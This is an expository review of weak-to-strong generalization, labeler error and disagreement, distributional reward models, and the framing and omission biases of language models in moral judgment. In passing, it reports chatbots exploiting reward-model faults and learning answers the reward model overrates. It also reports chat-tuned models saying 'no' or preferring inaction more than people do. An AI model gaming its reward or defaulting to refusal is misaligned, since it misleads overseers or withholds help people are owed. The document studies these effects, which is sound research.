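The proof treats every possible set of scores as a point, and the sets a student can produce as a region. The correct scores lie inside the region, and the weak labels may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the lines from the student to the labels and to the correct scores meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By an extension of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the correct scores is then at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the correct scores, which gives the bound.

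In the three invented sets of labels, the correct score for a right answer is 1, and we assume that the student learns the wording effect wherever there is one.

| Source of the errors | Weak labels' error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Every loss-framed case | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Half of each | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

When label errors are random slips, the student learns to give right answers a score of 0.8 because 80% of similar labels are right. Its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, but its verdicts are all correct. When the errors come from loss framing, the student fits the labels perfectly, and the bound guarantees only that its error is no larger than the labels' error.

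The bound assumes squared error, a convex region, a student that can represent the correct scores exactly, and enough data and training to find the best fit. The region is convex if, for example, developers train only a model's last linear layer. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms for a student that can only approximate the correct scores and learns from a limited sample. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to the kind of error measure commonly used in classification. They also relaxed the convexity requirement by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

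For moral labels, the most doubtful assumption is that the student can represent the correct scores. If the student cannot distinguish a nurse who lies to spare a family from one who lies to hide a mistake, but careful labelers do, it will fit their labels badly, and a developer who relied on the bound would mistake this failure for an improvement. Where labelers hold different values and there is no agreed correct verdict, misfit does not measure improvement.

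A student model can improve on its supervisor's labels only by disagreeing with them, and the amount of disagreement limits the improvement. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Cutting the disagreement to a quarter therefore halves the largest possible gain, and training pushes the student to agree with its labels. The paper also finds a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates overconfident labels will become overconfident too, which is a reason not to reduce a 60–40 split among labelers to a single certain label.

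*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that when a student learns from several supervisors, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best to learn from. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest errors. The same could happen with human labelers. A careless labeler who is right 80% of the time and errs at random could produce a nearly perfect student. A careful labeler who is right 90% of the time but errs on every loss-framed case could produce a student whose accuracy never rises above 90%.

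Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. A shared bias therefore stays hidden, as it did when 70 labelers condemned kind lies and 30 accepted them. Labels known to be correct can supply the missing information, and the number needed depends mainly on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on the student's size. Their proofs assume squared error and a student that learns in a strictly linear way, so they don't directly cover ordinary training of a whole language model.

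An experiment by Burns and colleagues also suggests that correct labels could be useful after training on flawed ones. On some of their language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on a model's internal features was right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when the model had first been trained on flawed labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to recover from the model's internal features. After training a model on flawed moral labels, a developer might recover the correct distinction by using a sample of labels that labelers had confirmed after rereading the cases and checking the facts.

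### Tests on safety and toxicity

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested the method on tasks closer to moral labeling. It used early language models, GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2. In the safety task, models learned to spot unsafe requests in a set of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe ones. In the toxicity task, they learned to continue a text without becoming abusive.

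| Task and score | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unsafe requests (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| The same, with several weak supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Average toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The toxicity PGR is 0.63 by Ye and colleagues' formula. The 0.373 they report is the share of the gap that remained. Students also judged better than their supervisors whether part of a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Voting among supervisors improved the safety labels only slightly, as one would expect if the supervisors shared many of their errors.

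These results provide little evidence about moral judgment. ChatGPT wrote safe requests for the safety task, so a model could do fairly well by recognizing ChatGPT's style. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the continuations, so the students learned that tool's standard of toxicity, which may be biased.

Yao and colleagues tested their theory on pairs of answers in which one was less harmful. A given student model did better when its supervisor was larger, and students with greater capacity tended to be worse calibrated. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) examined whether the properties that make a model trustworthy transfer from a weak model to a strong one. Ordinary training on the weak model's labels transferred them only to a limited degree, but also training both models explicitly for those properties helped considerably.

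In all these experiments, the weak labels came from small models, not people. A small model's mistakes come mostly from lack of ability, whereas a person may understand a case well and still be swayed by its wording. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise a strong model to see whether the results hold for human mistakes. A developer could test for framing effects by training a student model on people's labels for loss-framed cases, then showing it the same cases framed as gains. If its verdicts changed with the wording, it would have learned the effect. The developer wouldn't need to know the correct verdicts to run this test.

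### Do stronger models copy people's mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. Another model's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to predict, while the correct answers fit what the strong model has already learned.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this will hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which includes many of people's misjudgments, but they have seen much less of how a particular small model goes wrong. Human mistakes could therefore be easier for them to copy. Many human errors also follow short rules, which makes the problem worse. If labelers are harsher when the text mentions losses, for example, a student that learns this rule will predict their labels better than one that doesn't.

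*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example of labeler error. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be grasping it from the camera's angle, so people rewarded the wrong behavior. The paper also cites experiments in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

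The robot is weak evidence about how language models will respond to labels, because it learned to grasp from scratch, while a language model has already learned a lot about what its instructions mean. That could help the model answer correctly despite a labeler's mistake, but it could also help the model predict the mistake, and training on the mistaken label rewards predicting it.

The amount of training may determine whether a student model corrects its labelers' errors or copies them. A short period of training on varied labels may show the student which task is meant without teaching it the labelers' quirks, but longer training gives it more chance to learn them. Training an assistant with the resulting reward model can then magnify a small error, because the assistant may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues did not test this stage and list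 it as an open question. Their results with small supervisor models are probably too optimistic about framing effects and shared false beliefs, and more reliable about random slips, but testing this would require training strong students on mistakes that people actually make.

### Reinterpreting a label given under a false belief

Lang and Forré propose a way to learn from mistaken labels without copying the mistakes. If a developer knows what a labeler believed she was judging, the developer can treat her label as a judgment of what she believed was there instead of what was really there. The people who praised the robot hand thought it had grasped the ball, so their praise is good evidence that they value grasping.

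In their model, a person judges behavior by its features. Each feature has a value to the person, and the rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

Suppose a labeler rates a chatbot's advice on avoiding overdoses −3. She believes the advice has two relevant features: it helps people stay safe, and it increases drug use. She rates advice on avoiding food poisoning +2, and she believes its only relevant feature is that it helps people stay safe. If each feature has a strength of 1 wherever she believes it is present, she values safety at +2 and increased drug use at −5. If research shows that the overdose advice does not increase drug use, its rating under her own values is +2.

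With only the first rating, the developer would know that the two values add up to −3, but not whether the person dislikes increased drug use or safety advice. Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that it disappears if the features of every possible behavior can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the person believed were present in the examples she judged.

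They illustrate the condition with someone who evaluates computer code and overlooks a security flaw. If he never notices a flaw in any example, his ratings are equally consistent with disliking security flaws and liking them. One example in which he notices a flaw shows which is true, even if he still overlooks the other flaw. Labelers therefore don't have to understand every case, but they have to recognize each kind of harm in at least one case.

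Nobody has a complete list of a labeler's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a capable AI model to represent what is really there, and those of a second version of the model to represent what a typical person would believe. The second version could be the same model prompted to think like a human evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in training. A developer would learn the value of each feature from people's ratings and the second version's features, then apply those values to the first version's features. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it.

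The method is risky for moral labels because a wrong guess about a labeler's beliefs can discard one of her values. The labeler may object to helping people take drugs, whatever the consequences. If the developer assumes that she is worried about increased drug use, the method will change her considered "harmful" to "harmless". The same could happen if she does believe that the advice increases drug use, but only because she disapproves of drugs. The method relies on the belief model to identify mistakes because labels alone can't, so any error in that model becomes an error about her values. A developer could check the method by asking a sample of labelers what they believe, showing them the evidence, and seeing whether they change their labels as predicted.

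Labelers' beliefs about the AI system can also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeler who thinks the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if it is less skilled than the labeler assumed.

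To test whether such beliefs affect real preferences, the researchers recruited 259 people and divided them into three groups. One group first saw a car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After checks on attention and data quality, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The third group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that people gave with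 extremely high confidence, so it may not describe less certain preferences.

Labelers with similar values may still disagree about how a chatbot should respond. One may prefer that it refuse a question about poisons because she thinks the chatbot cannot tell a worried parent from a poisoner, while another may prefer that it answer because he thinks it can. If they would agree once they both knew the chatbot's abilities, their conflicting labels do not show a disagreement about values.

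Dandekar and colleagues would correct these beliefs before people label, by telling them about the system's known limits or regularly showing them how it currently behaves. In their simulations, accurate beliefs usually produced the best results, but for a simulated agent that moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed it never did so worked better than labels based on the true rate. Informing labelers is also safer than reinterpreting their answers, because labelers can decide whether the new information changes their answers.

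## What can a stronger model add when labelers hold different values?

Suppose 100 labelers judge a lie told out of kindness. 60 call it wrong and 40 call it acceptable, and none of them is making an error that a stronger model could correct. The model can still describe their disagreement more accurately than a description based on only a few labels, and it may be able to explain why they disagree.

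### No PGR without a target

All three scores in PGR depend on what counts as the right answer. Suppose a test has 100 cases like the kind lie, with labelers split 60 to 40 on each. The weak supervisor sides with the majority on 70 cases, and the student does so on 90. The ceiling model trains on whichever target the developer chooses, and we assume it learns this target as well as possible.

| Target | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
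|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.67 |
| The minority's verdict | 30% | 10% | 100% | −0.29 |
| The verdict of a labeler picked at random | 54% | 58% | 60% | 0.67 |

The student gives the same answers in every row. It has closed two thirds of the gap when judged by the majority's standard, but has become worse than its supervisor when judged by the minority's. We cannot tell from the labels which target is right, so PGR is undefined until someone chooses one. Even then it can mislead, because the PGR of 0.67 in the last row is a gain of only 4 percentage points.

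### The limits on agreement and prediction

The ceiling in the last row is 60%, even for a more capable model, because "wrong" agrees with 60 labelers and "acceptable" with 40. Varying the answer lowers agreement. A model that answered "wrong" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 40% of the time would agree with a random labeler 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

*Scruples* applies this idea to the Reddit verdicts using a hypothetical oracle that knows the exact share of people who would give each verdict on a story, but not which person gave which verdict. The true shares are unknown, so the paper estimates the oracle's score from the labels. In simulations with only three labels per story, the estimated accuracy was within about 1% of the true figure.

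A model can also forecast the label distribution instead of choosing a verdict. Log loss scores such a forecast by the probability it gave to the label that a random labeler then chooses. The penalty is −log₂ of that probability, in bits, so lower is better. A forecast of exactly 60–40 has an average penalty of

0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits

where 0.737 is −log₂(0.6) and 1.322 is −log₂(0.4). This minimum is the entropy of the split, and every other forecast does worse.

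| Forecast share for "wrong" | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 70% | 1.00 bits |
| 90% | 1.42 bits |
| 99% | 2.67 bits |

When labelers are this evenly divided, a forecast that matches their split exactly scores only 0.03 bits better than a 50/50 forecast, and one that confidently favors a single answer scores far worse than both.

Both limits apply when the model has no information about the individual labeler. Given which labelers put honesty first, it could predict nearly every label, apart from occasion noise. The 60% ceiling also applies only when the model must choose between the two verdicts. A chatbot that explained both views might satisfy more than 60 of the 100.

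Misfit also has a different meaning when labelers hold different values. Where a correct answer exists, the misfit bound counts a student's departure from its labels as gain. But if 60% of people think an act is wrong and the student puts that share at 90%, the departure only measures how far the student has moved from what people think. Real labels mix errors with values, so misfit is ambiguous. In the nurse example, correction moved the share from 60% to about 73%. Students at 73% and 47% are equally far from the recorded labels, but only the student at 73% has corrected any errors.

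### What a model can still contribute

A stronger model can better estimate how people's judgments are distributed when there are few labels. If a developer hires three labelers for a case that divides people 60 to 40, the majority of the three will side with the 40% about 35% of the time. A model can also use labels from similar cases. Suppose the case is a lie told out of kindness, and other such lies average 60% "wrong" and vary little, so the model gives that average the weight of 20 labels. If all three new labelers say "wrong", the model's estimate is (12 + 3) / (20 + 3), or 65%, instead of the 100% given by the three labels alone.

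The model's predictions also need to separate controversy from the model's own uncertainty. A prediction of 50% could mean that people divide evenly, or that they all agree but the model can't predict which answer they give. *Scruples* trains a model to predict a range of possible shares. A narrow range around 50% indicates controversy, while a wide one indicates uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models together, so that the fraction favoring an answer matches the fraction of labelers who prefer it. In the kind lie example, three of five reward models would favor condemning the lie. The method doesn't require records of who gave which label, and halving the permitted error only about doubles the number of reward models guaranteed to be enough.

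A model could also predict what each group would say about a case nobody has labeled, though the choice of groups matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But agreement within each group was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.38 for both women and men, so a single prediction for all women would be wrong about many of them.

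Some disputes that seem to be about values depend partly on factual claims that a well-informed model could identify. When labelers disagree about the advice on avoiding overdoses, for example, the model could list the factual claims each verdict might depend on and look up the evidence for labelers to consider. A model could also detect when people are answering different questions. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

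Finally, a model can link each verdict to the value that leads to it. All 100 labelers could accept the statement "if honesty outweighs kindness here, the lie was wrong", even though they disagree about whether it does. *ValueFlow* (2026) describes ValuePrism, a collection that links situations to values, rights and duties, and Kaleido, a small model that generates and explains such values for new situations. People preferred Kaleido's lists to those of its teacher model. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for systems that must reach one decision, comparing it to a court that issues a single ruling but records the dissenting opinions.

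### Distributional preference learning

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, which can't show whether people agree about the answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze what this number means when labels depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the instructions or a lapse of judgment. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins.

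Borda count can fail to reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of students lose 1 point each from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 10 points each, the average student gains 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons go against the information, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

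Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler of two versions, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A > B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the probabilities fit the labels. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so it can represent two opposed camps.

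Comparisons reveal how divisive an answer is because a divisive answer beats better answers and loses to worse ones more often than a bland answer with the same mean score. Suppose a good answer has a mean score of 1 and a poor one a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bland answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the poor answer 92% of the time and the good one 8% of the time. A divisive answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 beats the poor answer 63% of the time and the good one 37% of the time.

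Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They measured hidden context with r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's range. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The lower value for the combined labels shows that the method detected the mixture without any information about it. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets, so r² helps compare data sets but doesn't directly measure how much people disagree.

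They then made the reward model more cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range (the 1% point). The test paired safe answers with answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
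| Bell curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, since both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did until the researchers added the cautious rule. That rule also favors some values over others. In the college example, it would still leave out the grants because most students would slightly prefer not to read about them.

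The main limitation for moral labels is that lapses and differences in values both widen the range, so the range alone can't distinguish them. The labelers in this test had also answered two different questions, so the method detected a mixture of instructions rather than a conflict of values.

### Newer models of spread

Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on comparisons that several people had labeled. These models were better than ordinary reward models at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

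Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread, because the formula gives the same probabilities if you double every mean and every standard deviation. For example, a 60–40 split fits both a lead of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1 and a lead of 0.72 with standard deviations of 2.

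Their solution is to add two fixed thresholds, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". Suppose these lie at −1 and 1 on the scale. If 69% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 31% place it above the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 2. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is only 0.5, so people disagree much less about this answer.

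In the experiments, AI judges or another reward model produced the threshold labels by giving each answer a single score, so the labels carried no information about how people differ. Among models trained on MultiPref, an ordinary reward model reached 71.7% accuracy on one benchmark, a bell-curve model without anchors reached 73.2%, and bell-curve models with anchors reached between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of this gain may come from the AI judges' information about which answers are good, which the other models did not receive. On a second benchmark, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

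### Does keeping disagreement make better models?

Ali and colleagues tested this using 1,761 chatbot answers, each rated for toxicity by about three people on a five-point scale. The researchers turned these ratings into five training sets, trained seven language models on each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
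|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority votes. But the training sets probably differed in size, since there were 5,475 individual ratings and at most 1,761 majority ratings. People disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, which would leave about 260 in the set with unanimous ratings.

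Dataset size can't explain everything, because averaging left only one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging also removes the disagreement. The problem may be that majority voting works badly with three people and five options. If they choose 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, according to the paper's extended version (2025). That would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents minority views, and each trained model still had to answer everyone the same way.

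Fang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained ordinary reward models on the same pairs of answers, labeled with either the majority's choice or the share of labelers who preferred each answer, and then used the reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot trained with the majority version soon got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model's faults, while the one trained with the share version avoided this rapid decline. Another reward model scored the chatbots, though, so the result doesn't show which one people would prefer.

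*Hidden Consensus* examines what is lost when only one answer to a prompt is chosen as the winner. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion and language. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three, so choosing one winner discarded at least one other answer with majority support.

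Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people accepted most answers, not that they shared coherent reasons for doing so. Their written explanations are better evidence of shared reasons, but the paper discusses only a few. The study also did not involve training a reward model, so it cannot show how a chatbot's behavior would change.

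In 70% of judgments, the labeler accepted more than one answer. Some 60–40 splits in forced comparisons may therefore come from people who would accept either answer. Asking labelers about each answer separately would show this, and a developer could then look for an answer that both sides accept.

### When to correct, keep both or ask again

If a developer treats the 40 labelers who accept kind lies as mistaken, their view disappears from the training data, and a PGR based on the majority's verdict rises as a result. Treating every disagreement as a difference in values has the opposite problem, because a false belief about overdoses stays in the data as a "perspective" even though its holders would give it up if they knew the facts. Under the cautious rule, such a belief could even block a useful answer that most people support.

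Two measures that Xu and colleagues suggest would detect only one of these faults. "Minority regret" is how much worse off a minority is with the shared model than with one designed for that minority. "Pluralism fidelity" is how closely a model's answers match the spread of people's answers. If the recorded labels contain errors, a model can score well on fidelity by reproducing them.

A developer can use a simple rule to weigh the two faults against each other. Let p be the probability that a disputed label is a correctable error, V the loss from overruling a real value, M the loss from keeping a mistake, and A the loss from asking the labeler again. If asking settles whether the label is an error, the expected losses are as follows, and the developer should choose the option with the lowest.

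| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Correct the label | (1 − p) × V |
| Keep both answers | p × M |
| Ask again | A |

Suppose V is 6, M is 3 and A is 1. The developer should keep both answers if p is below 33%, ask again if p is between 33% and 83%, and correct the label if p is above 83%. If A were above 2, asking again would never be worthwhile, and the developer should correct the label only if p were above 67%.

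For Weber-Genzel and colleagues' sentence labels, these costs would favor asking about the 100 labels that the other labelers found most suspect. Of those, 47 were errors, which is too many to ignore and too few to correct without asking. About 11% of the remaining labels were errors, so the developer should leave those alone.

The rule needs adjusting in practice. A second look can also be wrong, which makes asking for one less worthwhile. But if many labelers share one doubtful belief, asking a few of them may be enough to decide how to treat the others' labels. Deciding how bad each outcome would be is also a value judgment. Keeping a mistaken label about a poison may be much worse than keeping one about rudeness, and people whose views a company has often ignored may set V higher than the company does.

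### What further improvement would require

A moral realist can say that one group of labelers is mistaken and that a wiser model might discover which. The 60% ceiling doesn't rule this out, because it only limits how often a model can agree with the labelers. If the 40% minority is right, a model that sided with them would be an improvement, even though it agreed with fewer people.

The developer can't tell from the labels which side is right, so the model would have to offer a moral argument, and the developer would need some reason to trust its judgment of such arguments. A good record on settled moral questions would help a little, but people mostly regard questions as settled when they agree on them, and a model could do well on those without knowing how to weigh honesty against kindness.

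If the argument points out something labelers overlooked and they withdraw their labels, the developer doesn't need realism to accept the correction. Realism matters only if the labelers understand the argument and still disagree.

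## Are stronger models free of these errors, and can their corrections be checked?

A developer who uses a model to correct people's labels needs to know whether the model makes the same mistakes they do, such as changing its verdict when the wording or order changes. Researchers test for this by giving a model two versions of the same moral case and comparing its verdicts.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

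*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared 285 people in the United States with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. People and models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

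The other problems showed a similar pattern. One was about a person who hates a job that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in these problems about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

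Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded. When cases adapted from Reddit were used to ask whether it was wrong to do something or wrong not to do it, the yes–no gap was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only on text and the one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. In Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier concludes that people's ratings of chatbot responses are not enough to detect such biases. One likely reason is that a labeler usually sees only one wording of a question, and a "no" to either wording can look sensible on its own.

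### Omission bias in later models

For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of cases to test more models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks, and the question is whether the driver should ask. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver should object. If a model answers "no" to both, the deer is left alive in the first version and killed in the second, so the model's answers are inconsistent about whether the deer should be put down. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

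Among the eight models in the main test, omission bias ranged from 6% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Gemma 3. Gemini also showed action bias in another 23% of pairs, so it was not especially consistent. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models showed omission bias in 49% of pairs and the larger in 11%. Among five additional models, the rate was 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GLM-4.6.

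These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which a language model gave conflicting answers when told to follow different ethical theories. The eight models' average rate was about 17% on a random sample of all the cases, compared with 30% on the selected ones. Answering "no" always meant not acting, so a model that tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. No people answered these cases, so the rates don't show whether the models are more biased than people.

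### What reasoning and new prompts remove

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that made the eight models write something before their final answer.

| What the model did first | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reasoned step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Stated a moral principle | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Gave a tentative answer, then argued against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
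| Gave a tentative answer, then imagined the reverse situation | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from 36% to 28%. The two prompts that began with a tentative answer made omission bias worse, perhaps because the models then justified their first answer. Stating a principle reduced omission bias in six of the eight models but raised it from 49% to 90% in the smaller Llama, so developers would need to test such a prompt on the model they plan to use.

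Reasoning also reduces sensitivity to negation without eliminating it. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something. Four small models accepted the act 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". Commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59%. Removing the randomness from a model's answers did not reduce the effect. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive than the non-reasoning version, but even the best reasoning models shifted on more complicated sentences about pursuing a goal "if it means" doing the act.

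Those complicated sentences change more than the word "not", so some of the shifts may be reasonable. The simpler test has the smaller problem of counting disagreement with "they should not" as acceptance of the act. People who read a sample of the responses found that this method overstated real endorsement by 38%, but they confirmed that the instability was real.

Ordinary paraphrases now rarely change a model's verdict. Madur (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning on and off in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* In both modes, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least 9 of 10 pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they suggest that these models don't react to every change of phrase.

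Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts across 100 cases. On the 21 cases where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of this rise is probably a statistical artifact, because Madur chose these cases for the models' disagreement, and some chance disagreements would disappear on any second measurement. Agreement over all 100 cases hardly changed.

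### What persists

Changing how a story is narrated still has a large effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 rewritten versions of 2,939 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Occasion noise would account for about that much, since each model gave conflicting verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unedited stories. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3% of verdicts.

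The task's layout mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the prompt's structure, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, two structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. They had balanced the test cases equally across four verdicts, which gave extra weight to unstable ones such as "no one at fault", so agreement may be higher for typical disputes. They also found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

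Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different answers when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The order of options also affects answers, but training can reduce this effect. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own comparisons of its arguments as the reward. Reversing two options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterward.

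The effects of perspective and task layout are the most worrying for someone correcting labels. A developer will usually use the same prompt for every label, so any bias the prompt causes will push many corrections in the same direction.

### Do models label moral content better than people?

A model with some biases could still be more accurate than the average labeler. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 people who had labeled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Labelers marked which of the moral concerns in Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) each text expressed.

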